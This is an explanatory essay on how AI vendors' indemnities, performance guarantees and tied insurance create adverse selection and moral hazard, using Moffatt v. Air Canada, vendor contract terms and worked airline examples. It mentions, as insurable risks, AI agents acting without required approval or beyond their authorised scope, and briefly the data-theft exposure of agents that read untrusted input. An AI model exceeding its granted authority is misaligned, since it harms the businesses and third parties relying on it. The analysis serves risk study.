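# Adverse selection and moral hazard when AI products carry built-in risk coverage

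## What built-in risk coverage is and why it changes behaviour

Built-in risk coverage is a promise, included with an AI product, to pay for certain losses. The company that sells the product (the vendor) may make the promise alone, or an insurer may back it. The customer, meaning the business or person who uses the product and decides what tasks and permissions to give it, pays for the promise as part of the price. Some promises cover only copyright claims, while others cover mistakes by AI agents, which are systems that act on a business's behalf as well as answer questions.

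Economists have long studied promises like these as a form of insurance. They worry that coverage may attract the people most likely to suffer a loss, and that people may take less care once they have it. AI products complicate this because the company that promises to pay is often also the one that can make the product safer.

### Who pays for a wrong refund

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Air Canada accepted no applications after travel, and it refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, an adjudicator at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88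 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The adjudicator called this "a remarkable submission" and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The sum was small because only one traveller claimed. Munich Re's *aiSure*, the German reinsurer's page on its AI policies, points out to potential buyers that an AI system that has a rule wrong will keep getting it wrong until somebody notices. Suppose an airline lets an AI agent handle refunds, and the agent promises money to several hundred travellers who have no right to it, at a total cost of $250,000. The travellers are third parties, meaning they had no part in the sale of the AI product.

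Without coverage, the airline pays. OpenAI's services agreement, for instance, makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs and for judging whether they are accurate enough for the purpose. If the airline did have a claim against its vendor, the amount it could recover would probably be limited. AI vendors typically cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

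If the vendor has given the airline an indemnity, a contractual promise to bear the airline's losses or legal costs from specified claims, the vendor pays for those claims. The indemnities that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google give their business customers cover intellectual property claims, as CSIS notes. A traveller demanding a promised refund is not making an intellectual property claim, so the airline would need a broader indemnity.

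When an insurance policy is tied to the product, an insurer pays the airline or the travellers. The loss affects the vendor only later, and only if the insurer charges the vendor more.

### The forms that coverage takes

An indemnity pays according to the customer's liability. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines a similar arrangement, the hold-harmless agreement, as a contract under which one party takes on another's liability. It also gives the general principle of indemnity in insurance, which is that the payment should put the person back roughly where they stood before the loss, and no better.

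Under a performance guarantee, the vendor pays if the product's measured performance falls short of a stated level. The software company Intercom offers such a guarantee on its customer-service agent, Fin, to customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month. It pays $1 million if Fin resolves fewer than 65% of them. The customer does not have to show that it lost anything, but a customer with a real loss may get nothing. An agent that resolved 70% of an airline's conversations would meet the target even if a few hundred of them ended in a false promise of a refund.

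Some guarantees do base the payment on the loss. Barker, which uses AI to value luxury assets that serve as loan collateral, pays the difference when a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers those payments. Mosaic, a specialty insurer, sells similar cover of up to €15 million with Munich Re. Its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the accuracy threshold varies by risk and depends on the guarantee the vendor gave its customer.

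A plain money-back offer is among the weakest forms of coverage in this group. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) lets a new customer who has used the agent in at least 250 paid conversations ask for its fees back within 90 days, up to $1 million. This limits what a dissatisfied customer spends on the product but does not cover the $250,000 owed to travellers.

In a tied insurance policy, an insurer promises to cover a particular product. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says it was the first company to go live with a policy based on AIUC-1, a certification from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and the losses it lists as insurable include an agent giving a customer incorrect information, as in the Air Canada case. A business that builds its own agent on the platform must still certify it to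 get the coverage, though ElevenLabs says such agents start "up to 75% of the way" to certification.

All of these differ from insurance that a customer buys separately. In November 2026 the US insurer Cowbell launched a standalone policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy covers many of the same risks, including an agent that acts without required approval or exceeds its authorised scope. One of Cowbell's examples is an accounts-payable agent that misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders with no human sign-off. The important difference is that, before setting terms, Cowbell asks how the particular business monitors its AI tools, how much authority it gives them and what controls it has. A vendor that includes the same promise in the same price for every customer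 may not have any of this information.

Some coverage is hard to classify as either built-in or separate. HSB, a Munich Re company, sells Google Cloud users an add-on to its cyber policy that covers their use of AI, with up to 20% off the premium (Munich Re, *HSB + Google Cloud*). The coverage is tied to one vendor's product, but customers buy it from the insurer (National Law Review, 2025) and must first run a report on their own cloud set-up and share it. Its effect on incentives is more like that of separate insurance.

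### Premium, retention, limit and exclusion

Take the airline again. Suppose that in any year there is a 4% chance of the $250,000 refund failure and otherwise no loss. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the amount:

0.04 × $250,000 = $10,000 a year.

Now suppose the airline has coverage with a retention of $25,000 and a limit of $200,000. The retention is the part of a loss that the covered party still bears, here through a deductible. The limit is the most that the payer will pay. When the failure happens, the airline bears the first $25,000 of the $250,000 loss. The payer covers the next $200,000, and the airline bears the remaining $25,000, so it bears $50,000 in all.

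The payer's expected claim cost is the probability multiplied by what it would owe:

0.04 × $200,000 = $8,000 a year.

The premium, the price of the coverage, has to cover this cost as well as the payer's expenses and profit. Suppose the premium is $10,500. With built-in coverage, the customer may never see that figure because it is included in the subscription price.

On average, the airline loses money on this coverage. It pays $10,500 and still expects to bear $2,000 a year in losses (4% of $50,000), for a total of $12,500, compared with an expected loss of $10,000 without coverage. The extra $2,500 protects it from a large bill at a bad time. In her lecture notes, the economist Amy Finkelstein gives the standard illustration that people would rather pay $10 for certain than face a one in ten thousand risk of paying $100,000. Finkelstein (2025), in *Asymmetric Information*, calls this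 the "free lunch" of insurance, since pooling many separate risks can leave everyone better off.

An exclusion removes some losses from the promise altogether. Life insurers, for example, refuse to pay for skydiving accidents. A vendor might refuse to pay for refunds that an agent issued after the airline switched off human approval. The airline would then bear the full $250,000 itself.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

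In practice, the figure we have so far fixed at 4% for the airline differs between customers and depends on what they do. The payer cannot observe those differences or the customers' behaviour very well. CSIS considers this gap in knowledge the most fundamental reason insurers struggle with AI, because they cannot see which models a business runs, what it uses them for, or whether the controls it describes exist.

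Adverse selection is the tendency of people with higher hidden risk to take up coverage priced for the average. For example, two airlines might look alike to a vendor, but one lets its agent handle only simple, low-value requests and has a 1% chance of the $250,000 failure, while the other lets its agent approve nearly anything and has a 7% chance. On the terms above, their expected claim costs are $2,000 and $14,000. A vendor that cannot tell them apart charges a pooled price, which is one price for customers whose expected losses differ. Here it would be $8,000 before expenses, which favours the risky airline at the cautious one's expense. If the cautious airline goes elsewhere, the vendor collects $8,000 to cover an expected claim cost of $14,000, even though neither airline has changed how it runs its agent.

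Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or more risk, when someone else pays for part of the loss. The airline with the 4% risk, for example, might keep it that low by spending $4,000 a year on staff to review unusual refunds. Without the review, the risk would be 6%. An airline with no coverage saves an expected $5,000 by reviewing (2% of $250,000), so the review is worth its cost. With coverage, the airline bears only $50,000 of any failure and the same review saves it an expected $1,000, so it has a reason to stop. If it stops, the payer's expected claim cost rises from $8,000 to $12,000. Across everyone involved, stopping the review saves $4,000 in staff time but adds $5,000 in expected losses, a net loss of $1,000. Finkelstein describes this as a wedge between private and social cost.

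Adverse selection concerns which customers sign up, and moral hazard concerns what they do afterwards. Finkelstein calls these hidden types and hidden actions. They are easy to confuse because in both cases the vendor sees customers with coverage make more claims than the price allowed for. Telling them apart requires asking what those customers would have done without coverage. If the same airline has more failures after it gets coverage than before, with the same agent and workload, that points to moral hazard. To detect adverse selection, Finkelstein suggests watching what happens when the price goes up. If the customers who leave are lower risk than the ones who stay, there is adverse selection.

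The right remedy depends on whether a vendor faces adverse selection or moral hazard. Requiring all customers to hold coverage addresses adverse selection, because cautious customers can no longer leave, but it gives no one a reason to be careful. A larger retention gives customers that reason, because they bear more of each loss themselves, but it also protects them less.

Adverse selection and moral hazard can also occur together. Some people choose generous coverage because they expect to change their behaviour once they have it. Economists call this selection on moral hazard, and Finkelstein compares it to the customers of an all-you-can-eat restaurant. An airline that plans to dismiss its refund reviewers has a particular reason to pick an AI product with coverage, yet its past record would still look good.

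### Two parties who can take care

In most textbook examples of insurance, only the covered party can do much to prevent the loss. A home insurer, for example, does not build the house. With an AI product, both the vendor that builds it and the customer who uses it can help prevent losses, and they control different precautions.

The customer chooses which tasks to give the agent, what permissions it has (whether it may only draft a refund or also send the money) and how often a person checks its work. The vendor chooses how much to spend on alignment work, which is the research, training and testing intended to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend without causing harm. A vendor that buys its model from another developer has less control, but it can still test the model, add safeguards or switch supplier. After a failure, it may be hard to tell which of them took too little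 care. Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so readers of the decision can't tell whether the fault lay in the software or in the information the airline gave it.

Built-in risk coverage moves part of the cost of failure from the customer to the vendor. For customers, the worry is the one in the review example, and sellers of coverage sometimes come close to advertising it. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends insured guarantees to AI vendors as a way to shorten sales, and asks, "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" A POC, or proof of concept, is a trial run before purchase. Munich Re examines a model's development and past performance before insuring it, so a second test by every customer might be partly wasted effort. But a trial also shows how the product behaves with the customer's own data and staff,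 and an insurer's examination would not necessarily catch a problem there.

Coverage gives the vendor, by contrast, more reason to reduce the risk. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers like the airline, each with a 4% risk and the same terms. Its expected claim cost is $8 million a year, so alignment work that halved the risk would save it $4 million a year. Without the coverage, that saving would go to the customers, and the vendor would gain only to the extent that they noticed the improvement and paid more for it.

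An insurer in the middle weakens this link unless it bases the premium on the covered party's own losses or measured safety, a practice called experience rating. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC prices its policies according to how safe the system is. Munich Re sets its premium by the quality of the model and the stability of its performance. A vendor that pays a flat premium saves nothing at renewal by making its product safer.

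The expected claim cost can be the same $8 million whether customers' losses are independent or correlated. If failures strike customers independently, about 40 of the 1,000 will claim in a typical year, and the vendor can plan for that. If all of them depend on one model with a hidden fault, their losses are correlated, and there may be no claims for many years and then 1,000 at once, for a total of $200 million. A vendor with $50 million in assets cannot pay that bill, so it has less reason to guard against it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

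A vendor could reduce its claims bill through alignment work, but it could also add exclusions, lower the coverage limit, or turn away the customers it thinks most likely to claim.

Built-in risk coverage raises two questions. Does it attract riskier customers and make customers less careful, and if so, by how much? And does expecting to pay claims lead a vendor to make its models safer?

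## What AI vendors promise to pay for and what they exclude

By late 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all made much the same promise to defend business customers sued for intellectual property infringement over the AI product's output, and to pay the judgment or settlement. For example, an airline could turn to its vendor if a photographer sued because the airline's AI-generated poster resembled one of their pictures. None of the five made a similar promise about refunds that the airline's AI agent offers by mistake.

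### Five intellectual property indemnities

Vendors' promises cover different products and customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) provide an indemnity for outputs to users of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, and to ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers. They do not list ChatGPT Business among the covered products. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit the indemnity to paid use, and a separate contract governs consumer accounts.

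Google Cloud publishes a list of the services it indemnifies. The customer must be paying for the service, not using credits or a free tier, according to the contract wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also has a list, made up of Amazon's own models and applications. Models that AWS resells from other developers are subject to those developers' terms.

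Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment applies to paid versions of the Copilot assistants, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained*, and to some products that customers configure themselves. For the configurable products, customers must also have put in place the safeguards listed in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*.

| Vendor | Claims | Products and tiers | Main conditions and exclusions | Cap |
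|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The service or its output infringes intellectual property | API; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare for outputs. No beta products | Safety and citation features in use; no altered or combined output; no known infringement; no trademark claims from use in trade | Outside the 12-month fee cap |
| Anthropic | Paid use, training data or output violates intellectual property | Paid commercial services | Use within the terms; nothing that arises from the customer's inputs, changes or combinations; no patents practised from an output; no trademark claims from use in trade | Outside the 12-month fee cap |
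| Google Cloud | Training data or output infringes intellectual property | Listed paid services, including Gemini models and Gemini in Workspace | Responsible use; no use after a rightsholder's notice; rights to any fine-tuning data; no trademark claims from use in trade | Depends on the main Google Cloud contract |
| Microsoft | Output infringes intellectual property | Paid Copilots, Azure OpenAI and other designated products | Built-in filters on; extra safeguards for configurable products; no trademark claims from use in trade | Microsoft promises to pay any adverse judgment or settlement |
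| AWS | Output infringes intellectual property | Listed, generally available services; several free tiers left out | Filters on; no infringing inputs; no infringement caused by fine-tuning; no use after notice; no trademark claims | No damages cap |

Most of these exclusions concern something the customer knows or controls. A customer can switch off a filter, paste in a competitor's brochure, or keep using an image after its owner objects, and the vendor may find out only when the claim arrives. The exclusions therefore counter moral hazard, and they are harsher than a deductible because a customer who switched off a required filter may have to pay the whole claim.

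All five vendors exclude trademark claims over a customer's use of output in trade. TechTarget gives the example of a customer who asks Copilot for an original logo and gets one that resembles somebody else's. The customer decides whether to put that logo on its products, and the vendor has little way of knowing in advance.

The wording on edited output matters because businesses seldom publish a model's output untouched. OpenAI withholds the indemnity if the customer modified the output or used it in combination with another company's products. Read literally, this could defeat a claim over a poster that the airline cropped and placed on its own website, even if the cropping had nothing to do with the infringement. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the modification or combination. AWS has no exclusion for editing output,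 and it refuses claims over a model the customer has fine-tuned only if the infringement would not have happened without the fine-tuning.

Anthropic excludes claims that arise from practising a patented invention contained in an output. If Claude suggests a manufacturing method and the customer builds a factory around it, Anthropic does not cover a patent owner's claim over that method. Neither OpenAI nor AWS lists this exclusion.

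AWS also requires customers making a claim to give prompt written notice, let AWS control the defence, and provide records sufficient to show that they qualify. A business that kept its filters on but has no record of it may struggle to prove it two years later.

### An uncapped promise beside a capped one

OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS place no ceiling on what they will pay under these indemnities. OpenAI and Anthropic do limit most other liability to the customer's fees over the previous 12 months. OpenAI wrote this division into its services agreement of May 2025, and its January 2026 agreement still exempts indemnities from the cap, as ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) records. (ConductAtlas is a service that monitors changes to companies' contracts.)

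The difference can be large. Suppose the airline pays its vendor $30,000 a year, and a photographer wins $250,000 from the airline over the poster. If no exclusion applies, the vendor owes the whole $250,000. Now suppose the agent's refund failure costs the airline $250,000. Even if the airline shows that the vendor broke the contract, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit its recovery to $30,000, leaving it with at least $220,000 of the loss. It might recover less, because Anthropic also excludes indirect losses such as lost profits and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate.

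An uncapped promise is still worth only what the vendor can pay. Copyright losses could well be correlated. If a court found that a widely used model reproduces copyrighted images, the owners might pursue many of its users at once. A large cloud company could probably pay more of those claims than a start-up making the same promise.

### How the promises have changed since 2023

Four of the five vendors made their promises within about four months. Microsoft (2023) announced its commitment on 7 September 2023 and offered the protection from 1 October. Its subsidiary GitHub had already made a narrower promise about its coding tool. IBM followed on 28 September and Google in October, according to the law firm Proskauer's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content*. OpenAI came next. Anthropic announced its indemnity on 19 December, effective from the new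 year, according to Mollod's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Once one large vendor offered the protection, the others may have found it hard to sell to cautious legal departments without it.

Since then, the vendors have mostly widened the indemnities by adding products. Microsoft extended its commitment to outputs from its Azure OpenAI service, provided customers adopt the required safeguards. AWS added three services on 20 August 2026, including its DevOps Agent and Security Agent (ConductAtlas, *AWS Service Terms*, 2026), and one more that October.

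Some changes limit coverage or are hard to interpret. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, joined the commitment on 1 June 2025, subject to conditions, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Copilot Studio copyright protection with conditions*. A year later, the licensing adviser SAMexpert reported that Microsoft had quietly removed the product's designation. Microsoft later logged a clarification of its "Covered Product" language. It is unclear whether Copilot Studio's customers lost protection or Microsoft only moved the wording. OpenAI excluded its new Prompt-to-Voice feature, which makes synthetic voices from written descriptions, from its indemnity.

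Vendors have consistently excluded unfinished products from their indemnities. OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta services, and AWS indemnifies only generally available features. Google's early wording also excluded pre-release offerings, as quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*. In May 2026, Google slightly softened the effect by clarifying that a pre-release component inside a finished service does not cancel its unrelated commitments for that service (Google Cloud, 2026).

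Two customers of the same vendor may also have different coverage, depending on when they signed. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised not to materially reduce the output indemnity without the customer's written consent. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively.

### An agent's mistakes

A vendor can put an agent on its indemnity list and still leave the customer to bear the losses from the agent's mistakes. For example, AWS will defend a customer if the AWS DevOps Agent writes code that copies someone's protected work. But the indemnity does not apply if the agent deletes the customer's live database, because nobody is alleging infringement.

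Under OpenAI's terms for agentic features, customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and they are responsible for its actions, including any transactions. They must also supervise it in proportion to what could go wrong. AWS likewise makes customers "solely responsible" for transactions and disputes in AgentCore Payments, which lets agents send payment instructions. AWS tells customers to add safeguards such as human approval where appropriate. Anthropic leaves customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose, including where a person should review them.

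Some customers have to indemnify the vendor. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer must defend OpenAI against third-party claims related to applications the customer built on OpenAI's services. If travellers sued OpenAI over the airline's refund agent, the airline might have to pay OpenAI's lawyers as well as its own. Google's customers already indemnify it for breaches of its acceptable use policy. In October 2026 Google extended the indemnification clause to breaches that involve AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. This change seems to expand the customers' indemnity, not Google's.

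Adverse selection and moral hazard may explain why vendors cover copyright claims but not agents' mistakes. Much of the risk of a copyright claim depends on the vendor's own choices, such as what it trained the model on and how well its filters work. The customer affects that risk through a few acts that a contract can describe, such as disabling a filter. An agent's mistakes depend much more on the task and the permissions the customer gives it. The two airlines with a 1% and a 7% chance of a refund failure use the same model, and a vendor that offered both a broad indemnity at one price would attract the airline with the 7% chance.

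When a vendor covers copyright claims but excludes losses from promises its AI agents make, claim costs give it a reason to improve its copyright filters but not to make those promises more reliable.

### Coverage backed by an insurer

Some vendors have turned to insurers for the risks that the standard indemnity leaves out. ElevenLabs announced its AIUC-backed policy in February 2026, but the announcement does not make clear who holds the policy. ElevenLabs says it has secured the insurance, which suggests that it is the policyholder, but customers must certify their own agents to get coverage, as if they would hold separate policies. ElevenLabs gives the example of a customer whose agent answers property enquiries and was certified in four weeks, but does not say whether that customer then bought insurance.

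ElevenLabs does not disclose the policy's insurer, limit, retention, price or exclusions. It also does not say whether a business that uses its agents, or a caller who gets wrong information, could claim on the policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists AIUC's liability product at $50 million, but that figure describes the product in general, and ElevenLabs may have bought less coverage.

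It matters who holds the policy, because liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others. If ElevenLabs holds it and its contract makes the customer responsible for the agent's mistakes, as the larger vendors' contracts do, ElevenLabs would owe the airline little after the agent falsely promised refunds to many travellers. Its insurer would then have little to pay. If the airline held a policy on its own certified agent, the insurer could pay what the airline owed the travellers. A buyer who reads only that the agents "can now be insured" cannot tell who would hold the policy.

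Google Cloud's Risk Protection Program, which includes HSB's add-on, is clearer on this point because customers buy the insurance themselves. The programme began in 2021 with Munich Re as its founding partner. In May 2025 Google added the insurers Beazley and Chubb, along with what it calls affirmative AI coverage, meaning that the policy expressly mentions AI, so customers need not argue that older wording includes it. Hansen and Shokrai (2025), in *Expanding our Risk Protection Program with new insurance partners and AI coverage*, write that it applies to a customer's "Google-related AI workloads" and builds on Google's existing indemnity. They do not list the kinds of AI failure it pays for, so Leung and colleagues counted the programme as an AI product but marked its coverage of each individual threat as unclear.

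Customers run the report in a Google tool called the Cyber Insurance Hub and share it with their chosen insurers. The report compares the customer's set-up with the CIS Benchmarks, a published standard for secure configuration, and the insurers use it to set individual prices. A broker helps complete the purchase. For some "digital natives", Google's term for customers that started on the internet, Beazley replaces its usual application with a one-page attestation.

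The insurer learns mostly about cloud security this way. Two airlines could have equally sound cloud configurations while one lets its agent approve refunds of any size, and Hansen and Shokrai mention nothing in the report that would reveal the difference.

### Performance guarantees

Munich Re's aiSure insures vendors' performance guarantees. It has been on sale since 2018 and predates all of the copyright promises. According to Leung and colleagues, its main use is to protect against model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the data it processes gradually diverges from its training data. For instance, a fraud detector trained on last year's scams may miss newer ones.

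This kind of guarantee is narrow. Leung and colleagues examined 55 AI threats and found that Munich Re publicly claims to cover 12 of them through aiSure, compared with 44 for AIUC's liability policy. They consider the narrower promise more precise because the parties tie it to a measurable commitment. Armilla, an insurance agency that specialises in AI, sells a product warranty that vendors similarly use to win over business buyers.

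Intercom publishes its terms, but the details of insured guarantees are usually in private contracts. A customer whose vendor advertises such a guarantee still needs to ask what the vendor measures and whose data it uses.

### Ordinary insurance is becoming a weaker fallback

A business whose vendor will not pay can turn to its own insurance. Most older policies did not mention AI, so a claim over a chatbot's bad advice might have succeeded under a policy for professional mistakes or general liability. Leung and colleagues call this "silent-AI exposure". The term follows "silent cyber", the insurers' name for hacking losses that fell under policies written without hacking in mind. Silent cyber became a pressing problem after the NotPetya attack of 2017.

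Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, issued generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which insurers using its forms could adopt from 1 January 2026. W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion, which it calls absolute, for several lines, including the policies that protect directors and those that cover professional errors. AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others have also filed exclusions. Some insurers of architects and engineers now refuse claims over AI-generated drawings and specifications.

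An exclusion's reach depends on its wording. Verisk's exclusion removes coverage for losses "arising out of" generative AI. Leung and colleagues counted it as excluding only three of their 55 threats because they wanted firm public evidence for each one, but they warn that a literal reading could exclude many more. A dispute over the airline's refund agent might depend on whether the loss arose from generative AI or from the airline's decision to let the agent approve payments unchecked.

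Their study is the most detailed public map of where AI coverage begins and ends. The authors took 55 threats from security catalogues, such as false outputs, hijacked agents and poisoned training data, and set them against 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older lines of insurance and six kinds of exclusion. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations. They found:

| Public position on the threat | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
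|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claimed as covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

The 52.7% could easily mislead because Leung and colleagues relied largely on insurers' marketing. If a product page mentioned "hallucination" (an AI system stating something false as fact), they counted that threat as covered. They treat their coverage figures as an upper bound and expect a count based on policy wording to be substantially lower. The choice of products also matters, because more than half of the 26 were included for their AI coverage, and a business with ordinary policies does not automatically own any of those.

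Nine insurance products claimed to cover intellectual property infringement, making it one of the two most widely covered threats. Insurers are therefore offering the most protection where the large vendors already give an indemnity. Eight products claimed to cover hallucination, and none claimed to cover "shadow AI", which is employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval.

Leung and colleagues also looked at what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it can see private information, read material from strangers and communicate with the outside world. The airline's refund agent would probably do all three, since it looks up bookings, reads travellers' messages and replies to them. No insurer in the study expressly covered or excluded the combination. Leung and colleagues argue that a business should first redesign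 the agent to remove one of the three abilities, and that insurance is no substitute for doing so.

No product was found to cover the combined loss when the failure of one foundation model hits thousands of businesses at once. An insurer might still pay a single customer's claim after such a failure.

Businesses can buy standalone AI liability insurance to replace some of the coverage that the exclusions remove. Cowbell offers a policy for small firms. Armilla began selling AI liability coverage in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Testudo, another specialist agency, started underwriting that month, and Munich Re's subsidiary HSB introduced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in March.

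### Who is left with which loss

A typical vendor promises to cover a third party's claim that AI output infringed a copyright, provided the customer kept the filters on, had the rights to its inputs and stopped when told to. If the vendor also offers a performance guarantee, it pays the customer when the product misses the agreed measure, but few vendors cover anything more.

The airline bears the losses from using the agent, including mistaken refunds, wrong advice, payments to the wrong account, a deleted database, and the staff time spent fixing these problems. It also bears trademark claims and any copyright claims that fall within an exclusion. Its own insurer might pay for some of this, but the policy is more likely to exclude AI with each renewal.

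Some losses never reach the airline or the vendor. Jake Moffatt recovered his money because he went to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, which many travellers would not have done. Another traveller might pay full fare and never find out that a chatbot was wrong to tell her no discount existed. An indemnity pays only when someone makes a claim, so it does nothing for her or for a photographer who never sees the poster.

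Third parties also bear the loss when the business that harmed them cannot pay. A small travel agency with $40,000 in assets might run an AI agent that causes $250,000 of harm to its customers. The customers could recover at most $40,000 from the agency, and the AI vendor's indemnity would not help them because it covers a different kind of claim. They could try suing the vendor directly. The 12-month cap might not bind them, since they never signed the contract, but they would still have to show that the vendor was legally at fault.

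## Who adopts an AI product when coverage is in the price

If a vendor paid for its AI agents' mistakes and added the expected cost of claims to the subscription price, the coverage would appeal to some businesses more than others. The vendor's actual claims costs would depend on which businesses signed up.

### What a price does when risk is hidden

The modern theory of this problem began in 1970, when the economist George Akerlof pointed out that a used car's owner knows whether it is a lemon and the buyer does not. Suppose owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $6,000, owners offer only the cars they value below $6,000. Those cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so no sensible buyer pays $6,000. Lowering the price to $4,000 doesn't help, because owners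 withdraw the better cars and the rest are worth only $3,000 on average to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars sell, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

*Risky Business* (Siegelman, 2024), a review essay on selection in insurance, explains that the price in Akerlof's market both balances supply and demand and determines the quality of what is for sale. In insurance, the customer is the one selling something of hidden quality, a risk, so a higher price leaves the insurer with a riskier group.

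This may be why insurers turn some people away instead of charging them more. The economist Nathan Hendren, whose work Siegelman describes, applied insurers' own underwriting manuals to thousands of people in a health survey and found that nearly 20% would have been ineligible for life insurance and 30% for long-term care insurance. A higher price would have driven away the healthier people in those groups and left the insurer with the less healthy ones. An AI vendor could have the same reason for refusing to cover payment agents at any price.

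Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz extended the theory in 1976 by letting insurers compete on the amount of coverage as well as on price. Suppose the two airlines, which have a 1% and a 7% chance of losing $250,000 to a refund failure, would each pay up to 20% more than a risk's expected cost to avoid it. Ignoring expenses, full coverage costs $2,500 a year for the cautious airline and $17,500 for the risky one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart would lose money selling the $2,500 policy, because the risky airline would buy it too.

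But it can sell a cheap policy with a very large deductible. If the deductible is $203,000, the policy covers only the last $47,000 of the loss, and the premium for a 1% risk is $470. To the risky airline, a 7% chance of paying the deductible feels like a cost of $17,052 a year. The premium brings the total to $17,522, so the airline prefers full coverage at $17,500. The cautious airline takes the cheap policy but is only $94 a year better off than with no coverage. Full coverage at its own fair price would have made it $500 better off.

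The customers have now sorted themselves, but the cautious one gets very little insurance as a result. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, a pooled price cannot last because a competitor can always attract the low-risk customers by offering slightly less coverage for less money. Sometimes no set of policies is stable. Siegelman warns that these results depend heavily on how the model describes competition, and that small changes in the assumptions can reverse them.

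An AI vendor could imitate this menu by selling two versions of its product with different amounts of coverage. OpenAI's output indemnity, which lists ChatGPT Enterprise but not ChatGPT Business, comes close. But the two versions differ in other ways too, so OpenAI can infer little about a customer's risk from which version the customer chooses.

### When customers cannot decline the coverage

In both of these theories, a customer can refuse the insurance and carry on as before. Built-in coverage removes that option. An airline that does not want to pay for coverage of mistaken refunds has to find another AI agent, so its choice also depends on how accurate each agent is and whether it works with the booking system.

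The US Supreme Court considered a similar situation in 1978, when Los Angeles's water and power department made women contribute more than men to its pension plan because women live longer on average. One argument for allowing this was that equal contributions would drive men out of the plan. The Court answered that a worker who wanted to leave the plan would also have to leave the job, and that few would do so over one slightly overpriced benefit. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Siegelman, 2004) cites the case as a rare instance of a court not accepting a warning about adverse selection.

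Credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies, gives more direct evidence. Gerald McAfee, a life insurance salesman, learned that his wife had terminal cancer and had her make 17 large purchases on credit, totaling $188,000, each with this insurance. When the insurers sued, an appeals court in Washington state held that the couple had no duty to disclose an illness nobody had asked about, except to the insurer that employed McAfee. Yet credit life insurers still do not ask about health. Siegelman infers in a 2024 essay that few borrowers can be doing what the McAfees did, since one extra question on the form would stop them. This is plausibly because most borrowers want the loan and hardly think about the insurance.

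Tying coverage to another product can keep low-risk customers in the insurance pool. With an AI product, it can also change who takes on the risk. Borrowers can die whether or not their loan comes with life insurance, but a business can only have losses from an AI agent if it uses one. It may buy the agent only because somebody else will pay for those losses.

### Three groups of customers

Suppose an AI agent has three equally large groups of potential customers. One would use it to search and summarise documents, another to answer support questions and the third to make payments. Leave aside the ordinary subscription price, and suppose again that bearing a risk feels 20% worse than paying its expected cost.

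| Dollars per customer per year | Documents | Support | Payments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gain before losses | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Expected loss | 100 | 500 | 3,000 |
| How costly the risk feels if uncovered | 120 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Net gain without coverage | 1,380 | 1,400 | −1,100 |
| Net gain with full coverage at a pooled price of 1,200 | 300 | 800 | 1,300 |

Without coverage, the documents and support users adopt the product, and the payments users rightly stay away because the agent would earn them $2,500 a year and cost them $3,000.

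Now the vendor covers every loss in full and charges everyone the average expected loss:

($100 + $500 + $3,000) ÷ 3 = $1,200.

All three groups adopt. The payments users now gain the most, a net $1,300 each, even though their expected losses still exceed what the agent earns them by $500. The other two groups pay the difference. The total net gain for one customer from each group falls from $2,780 to $2,400, because coverage relieves the documents and support users of risk-bearing worth $120 to them but brings in payments use that wastes $500.

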